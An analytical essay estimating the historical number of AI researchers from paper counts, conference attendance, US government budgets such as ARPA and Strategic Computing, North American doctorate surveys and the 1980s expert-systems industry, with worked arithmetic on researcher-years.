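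Language models have the opposite effect on the count, because they let people write papers faster. Lu and colleagues refer to a recent boost in research productivity from these tools. If AI help let each author write a third more papers a year, the same number of papers would need only three-quarters as many people. AI papers increased by 6.3% in 2024, but if papers per author rose by 10% that year and teams stayed the same size, the number of authors fell by about 3%. Paper counts for 2025 and 2026 are probably an even less reliable guide to the number of researchers, because the tools have improved and more people use them.

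### Conference attendance

Conference attendance measures the field's size in people instead of papers. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) first met in 1969, and the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, held its first conference in 1980. Both conferences drew several thousand people at the height of the expert-systems boom in the mid-1980s and far fewer in the 1990s. AAAI's membership rose and fell similarly.

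Many conference visitors in the 1980s wanted to buy or sell expert systems and had little reason to return after the market collapsed. Meanwhile, the number of papers at least doubled between 1985 and 1990, and again by 1995. Better coverage of later years in the database could hide a small decline. But Haigh also found no exodus of established professors, so research probably declined less than attendance did.

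Most of the growth in attendance took place at conferences on machine learning and computer vision. The largest is NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which began in 1987 (as NIPS) with several hundred participants and had 26,380 in 2025. The AAAI conference had about 6,290 attendees that year, which is in the same range as its peak four decades earlier, and IJCAI had only 2,370, so these two events alone show little of the field's growth.

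Attendance at the conferences that Stanford HAI tracks rose about 18% from 2024 to 2025, excluding three conferences that were counted only in 2025. NeurIPS accounted for half of that rise. Two of the excluded conferences, on computational linguistics and on user interfaces, were left out of the 2024 total, and the third, on computer vision, meets only every other year. With all three included, attendance rose 38%, from the 73,260 reported in the 2025 edition to 101,120. Some large events shrank, including CVPR, the main yearly conference on computer vision, where attendance fell from 12,000 to 9,380, perhaps because of its location.

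Over the longer term, attendance has grown about twice as fast as papers. It increased by more than 60,000 between 2014 and 2024, so it was at most about 13,000 in 2014 and grew by an average of more than 18% a year. Some of this growth came from new conferences. If attendance tracks the number of committed researchers more closely than papers do, an even larger share of the field's work is recent than publication counts imply.

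Conference attendance during the pandemic is not a useful measure of the field's growth. Most conferences moved online in 2020, and attendance at nine of them almost doubled. By 2022 in-person meetings had resumed and the total had returned to its pre-pandemic level. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025) warns that online attendance is hard to measure exactly. The yearly totals still combine online and in-person participants.

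Limited space can distort attendance figures too. Tickets for the main NeurIPS conference in 2018 sold out in about 12 minutes, so attendance that year reflected the size of the venue more than the number of people who wanted to come. But attendance figures also include recruiters, investors, journalists and sales staff, who do no research.

The largest correction is for people who attend more than one conference. If the average participant in 2025 went to two of the tracked conferences, and 70% of participants were researchers, the total attendance of 101,120 represents about 35,000 researchers. If the average was 1.2 conferences and 90% were researchers, it represents about 76,000. Nobody has measured the average or the share of researchers, but even the higher result is less than a fifth of 387,000, the lowest estimate of researchers for 2024 based on the paper count.

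Both figures could be roughly right. Most people who write an AI paper in a given year do not attend a major conference, because their paper appeared in a journal or at a smaller event, or because they cannot afford the trip. Those who do attend are more likely to spend most of their time on AI. Attendance is therefore closer to the number of full-time AI researchers, although it leaves out company researchers who stay home because their employers no longer let them publish.

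## What do government budgets from 1960 to 2000 say about the number of researchers?

The US government paid for most American AI research from the early 1960s into the 1990s, so its budgets can be used to estimate the number of researchers without relying on databases of papers. Judging by those budgets, federal money supported fewer than 100 full-time AI researchers in the mid-1960s and roughly 1,250 to 1,700 in 1987. Both estimates depend on an assumed cost per researcher and exclude research funded by companies, universities or other countries.

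### From dollars to researcher-years

The conversion is a single line of arithmetic:

researcher-years = money spent × share for AI research ÷ yearly cost of one researcher

The first term has to be money spent, because governments often provide less than they announce. The second term is usually the hardest to find, because agencies tend to fund AI inside larger computing programmes. SCSP (2024), a US technology-policy group, complained that the government still had no standard, timely way of reporting its AI research spending.

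A researcher costs much more than a salary. When McCarthy and Minsky set up MIT's Artificial Intelligence Project in 1957, they got "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch". The budget had to cover three support staff for two professors, as well as computer time and the university's overheads. Dividing it by a professor's salary would greatly overestimate the number of researchers.

The estimates below assume that one researcher-year cost $150,000 in 1987 prices. The plausible range is perhaps from $100,000 for a university group with many doctoral students to $250,000 for engineers at a defence firm with expensive equipment. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. Each budget must be divided by the cost of a researcher-year in the same year's prices. Adjusted for US consumer prices, $150,000 in 1987 is equivalent to about $42,000 in 1965 and $227,000 in 2000.

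Even a perfect conversion of budgets into numbers of researchers would miss some people, because a federal grant often pays only part of a professor's salary and the university pays the rest.

### ARPA and the first laboratories

The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing, describes the AI projects of the 1950s as modest. The Air Force and the Navy paid for most of Newell and Simon's work. Funding grew from 1962, when ARPA set up its Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). The office made MIT and Carnegie Tech, later Carnegie Mellon, its first centres for AI, and added Stanford after McCarthy moved there in 1963. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) followed in 1966, and nine other universities formed a second tier with less money.

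For most of the 1960s, IPTO had no separate budget for AI. It funded AI research within larger projects, such as Project MAC at MIT, which developed computers that many people could use at once. Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, or roughly $770,000. That is about $2.8 million in 1987 prices, enough for 18 full-time researchers at $150,000 each. The full range of costs per researcher gives 11 to 28 researchers.

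This figure puts a rough limit on the size of the field. Haigh's *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) repeats a report that ARPA spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world, and that most of the money went to MIT and Stanford. If Stanford got about as much as MIT, ARPA was paying for fewer than 75 researchers, and the world had fewer than 150. With the lowest cost per researcher, the worldwide limit rises to about 220. These numbers fit the paper count of at most 370 for 1965, but they probably leave out many people who worked on speech or pattern recognition without calling it AI.

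### The cuts of the 1970s

In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct military use. Congress repealed the amendment a year later, but the department kept to the new policy. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of DARPA's main AI programme of the 1980s, reports that the agency's overall funding fell steadily in constant prices from 1970 to 1976. Inflation caused part of this fall. US consumer prices rose by nearly half over those six years, so a budget fixed in dollars would have lost about a third of its value.

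George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, demanded milestones and practical results from AI researchers. At the start of the decade, IPTO spent about 60% of its money on basic research and 40% on applied research. Under Heilmeier, those shares roughly reversed. This hurt people who wanted to pursue open-ended questions, but applied research still counts as research by the OECD's definition. Someone who switched from proving theorems to building a planning system for the Navy may have remained an AI researcher.

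Ending a single programme could affect dozens of research jobs. In 1971 IPTO committed $3 million a year for five years to software that could understand continuous speech. The main groups were at Carnegie Mellon, SRI, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies, BBN and the System Development Corporation. The money would have paid for about 50 full-time researchers, or 30 to 75 depending on the cost of each researcher. DARPA ended the programme after five years and did not fund a planned second phase. Some researchers moved to companies. James and Janet Baker, who had worked on speech at Carnegie Mellon, took doctorates in 1975, joined IBM's speech group and later founded Dragon Systems.

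DARPA also moved money out of robotics, which hurt SRI in particular. But the National Research Council found that the agency's AI funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon hardly fell when IPTO began to supervise it more closely.

### Britain and the Lighthill report

In Britain, university research in AI depended mainly on funding from the Science Research Council. A large grant from the council helped to found the University of Edinburgh's department of machine intelligence in the 1960s, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025). By the early 1970s the council doubted that the work was delivering what researchers had promised, and it asked James Lighthill, a mathematician who did not specialise in AI, to review the field.

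Lighthill spent 39 working days on his review, which divided AI into three parts: advanced automation, computer studies of the brain, and the "bridge" between them, which included general-purpose robots. He supported the work on automation and the brain but thought the bridge had failed. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council steered the supposedly independent review from the start. Haigh goes further, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh.

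The effect of Lighthill's report (1973) on the number of British researchers is hard to work out from budgets. According to the introduction to an archived copy of the report, the Science Research Council funded AI as part of computer science, so finding the AI spending would mean sorting the council's accounts project by project. Some researchers could also have kept their grants by moving to automation or brain modelling, and a count based on the content of their work would still include many of them.

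The later testimony is mixed. In 1982 Lighthill claimed that the changes after the report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", though he was defending his own record. The same year Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer advised the council to upgrade Edinburgh's staff and facilities significantly. Needham had broadly agreed with Lighthill in 1973, so his advice is fairly good evidence that the group had become too small.

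The loss was probably small compared with the worldwide total. Britain had only two main AI groups at the time, at Edinburgh and Sussex. Even if the country had 50 fewer full-time researchers for ten years, it would have lost only 500 researcher-years. Americans disagree about whether the report also reduced funding in the United States. It helped prompt a review of DARPA's AI programme, but Saul Amarel, who later ran DARPA's computing office, said that "it didn't affect this country".

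### Federal AI spending in the 1980s

The best budget data cover 1984 to 1988. The National Research Council reprinted estimates from a 1992 study by Goldstein, both including and excluding Strategic Computing, a large DARPA programme that began in 1983. Roland and Shiman give yearly totals for that programme, so we can check how much of it Goldstein counted as AI.

| Millions of dollars | 1984 | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 |
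|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI research outside Strategic Computing | 56.6 | 94.1 | 136 | 165 | 159 |
| Strategic Computing money counted as AI | 49 | 63 | 116 | 92 | 115 |
| Total federal AI research | 105.6 | 157.1 | 252 | 257 | 274 |
| Whole Strategic Computing budget | – | 68.2 | 116 | 102.3 | 132 |

Goldstein counts between 87% and 100% of Strategic Computing as AI research. That share is far too high for estimating the number of AI researchers, because the programme also paid for computer chips, new parallel computers and military prototypes. Its AI section had a budget of only $19.8 million in 1986 and $22.9 million in 1987. Counting only that section lowers the federal total for 1987 from $257 million to $188 million.

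At $150,000 each, these totals would pay for about 1,700 and 1,250 researchers. The full range of costs gives 750 to 2,600.

The number of researchers probably grew more slowly than the budget. Federal AI spending rose 2.6-fold from 1984 to 1988, or about 2.3-fold after inflation. But a shortage of specialists was pushing up their pay, as Haigh describes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). If the cost of an AI researcher rose 20% more than prices did, the number of researchers would have grown only about 1.9-fold.

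The budgets also suggest that the number of researchers grew by roughly 14% or 15% a year, from 75 in 1965 to between 1,250 and 1,700 in 1987. This is close to the rate of at least 15% for papers, but the agreement could be partly luck, because the 1965 figure covers only ARPA and is an upper limit based on one project. Dividing the 1987 figures by the growth rate (r/g) gives 10,000 to 12,000 federally funded researcher-years up to 1987, or 6,000 to 18,000 over the full range of costs.

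Comparing these estimates with the number of papers is a better test. The growth rates from the previous section imply at most 7,800 AI papers worldwide in 1987. If each took only 0.3 researcher-years, the lowest of the earlier conversion rates, the world had about 2,300 full-time AI researchers, and the US government was paying for more than half of them. That is hard to believe because Japan, Europe and many companies were spending heavily too. At one researcher-year per paper, the US government would have been paying for about a fifth of them. The budgets therefore suggest that 0.3 is too low for the 1980s.

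### Strategic Computing, worked in full

DARPA announced Strategic Computing as a ten-year, $1 billion programme. The agency hoped to develop chips, computers and AI software together and combine them into intelligent machines, including a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles.

DARPA had planned to spend $95 million on the programme in 1985 and $150 million in each later year, or $545 million for 1985 to 1988. The programme got about $419 million, 23% less. Part of the shortfall arose because some of its work on chips moved to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's missile-defence programme. Later cuts fell mainly on computer hardware. Between January and August 1986, the budget for new computer designs dropped from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million, while the AI section lost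 only 8%. Assuming that funding for AI researchers fell in proportion to the whole programme would therefore overstate their losses.

Over its full life, from 1983 to 1993, Strategic Computing cost $1.0004 billion, almost exactly what DARPA had announced, according to accounts Roland obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The accounts don't show whether these sums were payments or commitments to pay. Secret money also moved in and out of the budget, though a former DARPA official thought the inflows and outflows roughly cancelled out.

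In 1987 prices the total is about $930 million, if DARPA spent the money outside 1985–88 in fairly even amounts. The rest of the calculation depends on two assumptions:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost, 1987 prices | $930 million | $930 million | $930 million |
| Share for AI research | 20% | 40% | 90% |
| Cost per researcher-year | $250,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Researcher-years | 740 | 2,500 | 8,400 |

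The lowest share, 20%, is roughly what the AI section received in 1986 and 1987. It is probably too low, because teams working on the land vehicle and the military systems also did AI research. The highest share, 90%, follows Goldstein. The middle value is a guess that counts some of the research done within the applications.

The AI share affects the result most, changing it by a factor of 4.5, compared with 2.5 for the cost of a researcher and about 7% for the adjustment to 1987 prices.

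The extremes in the table are unlikely, because the two assumptions are connected. A share of 90% includes many contracts with defence firms, which received much of the programme's money and had expensive engineers and equipment, so it fits better with $250,000 per researcher. That combination gives 3,300 researcher-years. A share of 20% covers work more typical of university laboratories, so it fits better with $100,000 per researcher, which gives 1,900 researcher-years.

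The number of projects provides a weak check on the assumed cost of $150,000 per researcher. In 1987 the programme had 153 projects at 91 institutions and a budget of $102.3 million, or about $670,000 per project. At the assumed cost, the average project could support four or five people full time, which is a plausible size for a research group.

These estimates leave out money from other organisations. The two teams of companies developing the pilot's assistant paid half its cost, and the Strategic Defense Initiative contributed $209 million by 1992, mainly for new kinds of computer.

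### Japan, Europe and the gaps elsewhere

Strategic Computing was partly a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project (1982–92), which aimed to build computers that people could use in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and pioneer of expert systems, campaigned for American spending by presenting the Japanese project as an economic threat. Around the same time, Britain started its Alvey programme and the European Community started ESPRIT.

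The budgets of Alvey and ESPRIT are probably even harder to convert into numbers of AI researchers than Strategic Computing's. Both programs covered information technology in general, from chips to software engineering, so treating their whole budgets as AI spending would give far too many AI researchers. Both also shared costs with companies, so counting only the public money would miss some of the people who did the work. Lists of project staff would be much better evidence than the budget totals.

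Funding from other governments could still add substantially to the world total. If Japan, Britain and the rest of Europe together paid for as many AI researchers as the US government did in 1987, the number of publicly funded researchers would double to between 2,500 and 3,400.

Soviet researchers also worked on AI. In 1972 a group from the Academy of Sciences' mathematical institute in Novosibirsk met researchers from Edinburgh, SRI and MIT in Scotland. For the Soviet Union and for China before its market reforms, staff lists would be more useful than budgets, because the state set salaries and exchange rates. An estimate that leaves out both countries is too low by an unknown amount. Such omissions are easy to overlook because, as Haigh points out, English-language histories have treated AI as almost entirely British and American.

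### DARPA and the National Science Foundation in the 1990s

In the 1990s DARPA again spread its AI money across wider programmes. One of them, Intelligent Systems and Software, received about $60 million in 1995 but also covered software development and manufacturing. The agency's basic research budget for information sciences, which included AI, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, a cut of about 45% after inflation.

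The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of university science, was meanwhile spending more. Its division for information and intelligent systems received $169 million in 2011, which Muehlhauser and Sinick found was 530% more than in 1996, so the 1996 budget must have been about $27 million. The budget grew by between 4% and 20% in most years, and by 60% in 2003, so it was probably around $40 million in 2000.

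Much of this money went to databases and to research on how people use computers. The division had three programmes in 2011, and only one, Robust Intelligence, was mainly about AI. If a third of the money went to AI in earlier years too, the NSF's AI budget was about $9 million in 1996 and $13 million in 2000. At the assumed cost per researcher, that would pay for about 45 full-time researchers in 1996 and 60 in 2000. The extra 15 could not have replaced everyone DARPA stopped supporting, if DARPA cut AI by the same proportion as its other work. The number of people with NSF grants was probably much higher, since many grants pay for a graduate student and a month or two of a professor's time.

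### Did AI winters reduce the number of researchers?

The evidence for a decline is stronger for the 1990s than for the 1970s. Haigh argues that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s. SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978 it had 3,500, having grown about 23% a year during a period many accounts call a winter. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

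Membership measures interest as well as research, and according to the group's own bulletin, many people in AI worked mainly in other fields, so the number of full-time researchers may have grown much more slowly. But membership nearly tripled while the number of papers also rose, so a large fall in research over that time would be surprising. The cuts fell on a few famous laboratories, whose members later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so people in the field may remember the cuts as larger than they were.

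Some lines of research did shrink. American funding for machine translation mostly ended after a critical report by a government-sponsored committee in 1966, well before the usual dates for an AI winter. Funding for speech and robotics research was also cut in the 1970s. A count of work on one of these problems could fall sharply while the whole field kept growing.

At the start of the second AI winter, civilian agencies made up for DARPA's cuts. DARPA's spending on basic AI research fell from $44 million in 1987 to $36 million in 1988, while civilian agencies raised theirs from $26.5 million to $35 million. Total federal spending on basic AI research stayed at about $86 million, a small decrease after inflation. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

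DARPA abandoned its land vehicle at the end of 1987, its basic research budget shrank, and combined attendance at AI conferences kept falling until about 1999. *Whither AI*, a retrospective on AAAI in 1993–95, describes continuing concern about an AI winter. Fewer grants meant fewer openings for junior researchers. Professors who lost their grants may also have spent more time teaching, and if so, the number of full-time-equivalent researchers fell more than the headcount.

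If the second winter removed 30% of 1,500 federally funded researchers for ten years, the loss would be 4,500 researcher-years. That is about 8% of all the work up to 1995, using the lowest estimate from papers, but only 0.5% of the lowest estimate up to 2024.

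## How many AI researchers did universities train and employ?

Universities in the United States and Canada awarded about 1,000 doctorates in computing a year in the early 1990s, and perhaps 140 to 190 of these were in AI. By 2025 the number in AI was probably over 600 a year. Judging from these numbers, specialists in the two countries did roughly 43,000 researcher-years of AI research from 2010 to 2024, nearly half of it while they were students.

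Doctorates are a steadier measure than papers or budgets because the degree has meant much the same thing for decades. The US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) counts a degree as a research doctorate only if it required an original contribution, usually a dissertation, so each one represents several years of research. Universities report new doctorates every year, and surveys record many graduates' first jobs, which helps estimate how many stayed in research.

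### The surveys and their gaps

The longest record is the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association (CRA) sends every year to North American departments that award doctorates in computing. Orrin Taulbee of the University of Pittsburgh ran it from 1970 to 1984. The survey first reported graduates' specialties in 1993–94, although many departments could not supply them (Andrews, 1994, *1993-1994 CRA Taulbee Survey*).

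Some departments never reply. After the next survey, CRA staff telephoned the 9% that had not answered and found 73 more doctorates, which raised the total from 1,006 to 1,079 (Andrews, 1997, *1994-1995 CRA Taulbee Survey*). These departments had awarded only 7% of the degrees, so they were slightly smaller than average. Response rates later fell, and Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada* gives a range of 61% to 83% since 2004. For 2000–01, when 80% replied, an estimate from Grinnell College raises the total from 933 to 1,165. That may be a little too high, because it assumes that the missing departments were as large as the others.

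The other main source is the Survey of Earned Doctorates, a yearly census of people who receive research doctorates from US universities. It adopted a new list of fields in 2021, and NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients, by detailed field of doctorate* has AI figures only from that year on. The number of doctorates in AI rose from 167 in 2021 to 295 in 2024. The number in a separate field, data mining and machine learning, fell from 259 in 2022 to 220 in 2024, so some of the growth in AI may come from doctorates being classified differently. The two fields together had 515 doctorates in 2024, but another 1,772 were in plain "computer science", and many of those graduates probably wrote dissertations about AI too.

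Counting degrees by name would miss nearly all AI doctorates. Only 4 of 136 departments offered a doctorate specifically in AI in 2025, according to CRA's *Artificial Intelligence & Data Science Programs*. The US government has had a code for AI degrees since 2016, but Stanford HAI found that very few universities use it.

For the decades before 1993, the best evidence is in dissertation databases, which list titles and abstracts. Searching them for terms such as "expert system" would find many AI theses, but also some that only applied the technique to a business problem such as managing investments. It would also miss researchers in speech or pattern recognition who avoided AI terms. Someone would have to read and classify the abstracts to get a reliable count.

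### AI doctorates since the 1990s

The figures for the United States and Canada come from several sources:

| Year | AI doctorates | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1993–95 | about 140–190 a year | all computing doctorates × AI's share in 2000–02 |
| 2000–01 | 129 | AI and robotics, in departments that replied |
| 2001–02 | 147 | AI and robotics, in departments that replied |
| 2010 | 154 | AI graduates with a known first job |
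| 2015 | 123 | AI graduates with a known first job |
| 2020 | 219 | AI graduates with a known first job |
| 2024 | 442 | AI graduates with a known first job |
| 2025 | about 620 | all computing doctorates × a recent AI share |

The counts for 2000–02 come from CRA tables, and those for 2010–24 come from Stanford HAI, which uses the Taulbee Survey. For 2025, CRA's *Doctoral Programs* reports 2,198 computing doctorates, with AI and machine learning again the largest specialty. Inside Higher Ed reported that this specialty made up 28% of computing doctorates in another recent year. The same share in 2025 would mean about 620 AI doctorates. The 28% excludes robotics and computer vision, so the number under the middle definition would be higher.

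The 2024 figure of 442 is too low, because departments often do not know where their graduates went. In 2025 they could not report a job for 29% of graduates. If the same share was missing in 2024, the true number was also about 620, not counting departments that did not reply.

North America produced about as many AI doctorates in 2015 as in 2001–02, when the Computing Research Association (CRA) had job information for 129 AI graduates. Over the same period, the number of AI papers published worldwide roughly tripled. The doctorate count may have stayed flat partly because the CRA's survey later separated robotics from AI. But much of the growth in papers must have come from other countries, other departments and people without an AI doctorate.

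After 2015 the number of new AI doctorates grew by about 15% a year, much faster than the number of papers. Students attracted by the boom in neural networks would have started to graduate in the second half of the decade.

The estimate for the period before 1993 is rougher. Andrews describes dramatic growth in computing doctorates in the 1980s. If the number of AI doctorates awarded each year grew by 15% annually until it reached 150 in 1993, universities had awarded about 1,100 in total by then. That is fewer than they awarded in 2023 and 2024 together, after correcting for missing graduates and departments.

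### From doctorates to researcher-years

A simple formula turns yearly doctorates into a number of active researchers:

researchers this year = last year's × (1 − exit rate) + new doctorates who stay in AI research

The exit rate is the share of researchers who retire, die or move to other work each year. At 5% a year, the average research career lasts about 20 years.

The calculation for 2010 to 2024 needs a starting number. If universities awarded 160 AI doctorates a year from 1994 to 2009, and 80% of the graduates stayed in research, the formula gives about 1,700 researchers at the end of 2009. The yearly figures from Stanford HAI also need raising to allow for missing graduates and departments, and a factor of 1.5 is a reasonable guess. For 2010, with a 5% exit rate, the result is:

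1,700 × 0.95 + 154 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 1,800

Repeating this step for each year to 2024 gives the middle column below. The other columns use the same starting number but different exit rates.

| Exit rate per year | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in 2024 | 4,900 | 4,000 | 2,900 |
| Person-years, 2010–24 | 45,000 | 38,000 | 30,000 |
| Researcher-years, at 60% of working time | 27,000 | 23,000 | 18,000 |

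A fivefold difference in the exit rate changes the number of researchers in 2024 by a factor of only 1.7, because many of them had graduated recently and had had little time to leave. The share who stay after graduating matters about as much. If 50% stayed instead of 80%, with the same starting number and a 5% exit rate, there would be 2,800 researchers in 2024 instead of 4,000.

Neither rate has been measured well. The Taulbee Survey tracks graduates only to their first jobs, and Vegso, in *CRA Taulbee Trends*, found even these hard to trace before 1984–85 because the categories had changed. Maryland Today's *UMD Among Top 5 Doctorate Producers in 5 Critical Tech Areas* reports researchers' complaints that the federal surveys of doctorates have gaps and are hard to link to other data.

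The formula leaves out the research people do before they graduate. Sixty-three departments that CRA has followed since 2020 had 10,056 doctoral students in computer science and awarded 1,351 doctorates in 2025, or 7.4 students per degree. The ratio was 9 in 2020. These ratios are higher than the usual length of a doctorate in years, partly because they include students who never finish, whose research also counts.

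Each new doctorate corresponds to about four researcher-years of student work, because there are eight student-years per degree and students spend half of each year on research. Universities awarded about 5,100 AI doctorates from 2010 to 2024, including the correction for missing ones, so students did about 20,000 researcher-years of work. Graduates did another 23,000, which brings the total to 43,000, so counting only people who already have doctorates would miss nearly half of the work.

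### Graduates who went to industry

Around 2000, universities were the main employers of new AI PhDs. They hired 63 of the 120 graduates in 2000–01 whose jobs CRA knew about, and companies hired 45. In 2001–02, after the dot-com crash, universities hired 78 of 129 and companies hired 39. The two sectors were still hiring about the same number in 2011. Companies then accounted for most of the growth in hiring, and their share reached 77% in 2022.

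The share of new AI doctorates who went to industry depends on which graduates are counted. An earlier edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index put it at 70.7%, probably because it included graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other situation. The trend toward industry has since reversed. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of new AI doctorates who went to universities rose from 79 to 145, while the number who went to companies rose only from 280 to 288. This may not last, since industry's share of new US doctorates across all of computing rose again in 2025, from 54.8% to 61.4%.

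Some graduates who join companies stay in AI research, at laboratories where they do more of it than a professor has time for. Others build products with known methods. First-job data do not separate the two groups, which is the main reason the 80% staying rate is uncertain.

### Professors and laboratory staff

Staff lists from the early laboratories could give a direct count of university researchers, but only if support staff are excluded. In MIT's AI project, support staff outnumbered researchers at first.

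For recent years the usual starting point is the whole computing faculty. Stanford HAI puts it at 6,683 people in the United States and Canada in 2024–25, of whom 4,220 had tenure or were on track for it. How many of them work on AI depends on the proxy:

| Method | AI professors |
|---|---|
| AI's share of computer science papers, narrowly defined: 10% | 420 |
| The same share including vision, language and machine learning: 20% | 840 |
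| AI's share of new computing doctorates: 28% | 1,180 |
| 620 AI doctorates a year ÷ 0.45 per professor | 1,380 |

The first two shares come from Muehlhauser and Sinick's survey for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and changed little from 1990 to 2010. They are probably too low for today. The 28% may be too high, because professors stay for decades and many current ones started when AI was a smaller subject. Stanford HAI found that AI's share of new US computer science doctorates rose from 10.2% in 2010 to 19.1% in 2021. The last method uses CRA's figure for the median department and assumes that AI professors supervise as many students as their colleagues.

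A reasonable estimate is therefore about 1,000 AI professors. If they spend 40% of their time on research, they do about 400 researcher-years of work each year. Most of them have doctorates and are already in the total of 43,000, so adding them would count most of them twice.

Data on professors who leave for industry are patchy. Andrews reports that 178 computing professors left their jobs in one year in the mid-1990s and 252 the year before, but these figures cover all specialties and all reasons for leaving, including retirement. The best-known moves came in 2013, when Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto joined Google and Yann LeCun of New York University joined Facebook. Both kept university posts, so adding a headcount of companies to one of universities would count them twice. In the other direction, 13% of new AI faculty in the United States and Canada came from industry in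 2019.

A professor who joins a company laboratory and stops teaching may do twice as much research as before. This raises the field's researcher-years in the short run, but the university loses someone who would have trained new researchers.

### Doctorates in the rest of the world

There is no comparable series of AI doctorates for Europe, China or Japan. The closest substitute is the OECD's count of doctorates in information and communication technologies, which include computer science. Among the 15 countries that Stanford HAI lists as having the most in 2023, the United States had 2,874, the United Kingdom 1,218, Germany 1,004 and France 830. The 15 countries together had 9,159, or 2.9 times as many as the United States and Canada combined. If AI's share of these degrees is similar everywhere, the worldwide totals for AI doctorates are at least 2.9 times the North American figures.

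The true factor is higher, because the OECD has no figures for China or India and the list does not include Japan. China accounted for 41% of the 100 most cited AI papers in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. If it also awarded 41% of the world's new AI doctorates, the factor would be nearly five, but this is only a rough indication because citations are a poor guide to the number of students.

The factor was smaller in the past. It may have been below two in the 1960s, when ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world, so applying today's factor to every decade would overstate the amount of early work. Measuring growth by American doctorates alone would understate it, because the rest of the world has been growing faster. From 2022 to 2023 the number of these technology doctorates rose by 4% in the United States and by 10% in the other 14 countries.

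Multiplying 43,000 by 2.9 gives about 125,000 researcher-years worldwide from 2010 to 2024, and multiplying it by five gives 215,000. Converting papers to researcher-years at the lowest rate gives about 600,000 for 2013 to 2024 alone. Most of this gap probably comes from people who work on AI without a doctorate in it. A headcount by the data company Zeki implies that the United States and Canada had about 104,000 AI contributors with doctorates in 2025. The formula gives 4,000 AI specialists there in 2024, or one for every 26 of those contributors.

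Many of the others must have trained in statistics, engineering, physics or medicine, or earned their doctorates abroad, and some spend only a little time on AI. Healthcare and bioinformatics are among the most common specialties in Zeki's data. Doctorate counts therefore measure the core of specialists fairly well but miss most of the people who contribute to published AI research.

The number of new American doctorates may start to fall in the coming years. The 63 departments that CRA follows admitted 15% fewer new doctoral students in computer science in 2025 than in 2024. In fall 2026, doctoral admissions across all subjects fell by 15% at 55 leading universities, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU). Most students admitted in these years would graduate around 2030 or later, so the number of new doctorates could stay high for several more years.

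## How many people worked in the expert-systems industry of the 1980s, and how many did research?

Doctorate counts miss most of the people who worked on AI in companies, and in the 1980s companies began hiring for AI on a large scale. Around 1987 the expert-systems industry probably employed about 5,600 people in the United States and 8,400 worldwide, though the true figures could be half or twice as large. Perhaps a tenth of them did research.

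### What the industry sold

Some companies built complete expert systems for customers. Others sold shells, which contained the reasoning part of an expert system but no rules, so that customers could add their own. MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers wrote in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics, became a general tool of this kind when its medical rules were removed. Some of the same researchers helped found IntelliCorp, whose shell KEE cost about $60,000.

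The most expensive products were Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of American AI research. Ordinary computers ran large Lisp programs slowly. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI) grew out of MIT's AI laboratory in 1980 to sell these machines. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips 1999), a history of the two companies, reports that the price of a Symbolics machine fell from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years.

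The best-known expert system was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to choose the parts for each computer it sold. A typical computer had about 90 components, and many rules governed how they could fit together. John McDermott and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon delivered the first version in 1980, with about 750 rules. Time's *Technology* put DEC's savings from XCON at $25 million a year.

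XCON also needed constant work. Soloway (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that it had grown to 6,200 rules after seven years and that about half of them changed every year. DEC's staff therefore had to write or revise about 3,100 rules a year. If one person could handle 100 to 300 a year, including testing, this would have taken 10 to 31 people.

Hardly any of that work was research by the OECD's definition, because the staff were applying a known method to new products. McDermott's original project was research, since nobody knew whether a program of this kind could do the job. At least some of DEC's later work on RIME, a new language meant to make the rules easier to change, was probably research too.

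### How much money the industry made

Published estimates of the industry's size differ widely, mainly because they cover different products. *AI becomes an industry (1980–present)* (2020) describes an industry that grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, with hundreds of companies, but its figures include robots and vision systems. The US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* put the world market for AI systems at about $900 million in 1993.

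The figures for Lisp machines and expert-system tools are smaller still:

| Millions of dollars | 1985 | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisp machines, all makers | 85 | 200 | – | – | – |
| Symbolics alone (fiscal years) | 69 | 114 | 104 | 81 | – |
| US sellers of expert-system tools | – | – | – | 88 | 105 |

Phillips took the totals for Lisp machines from two different publications, so the market may not have more than doubled in a year. The 1986 total looks sound, because Phillips gives Symbolics 58% of it, or $116 million, which is close to the $114 million in revenue that Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues report for the company that year in *Symbolics, Inc*.

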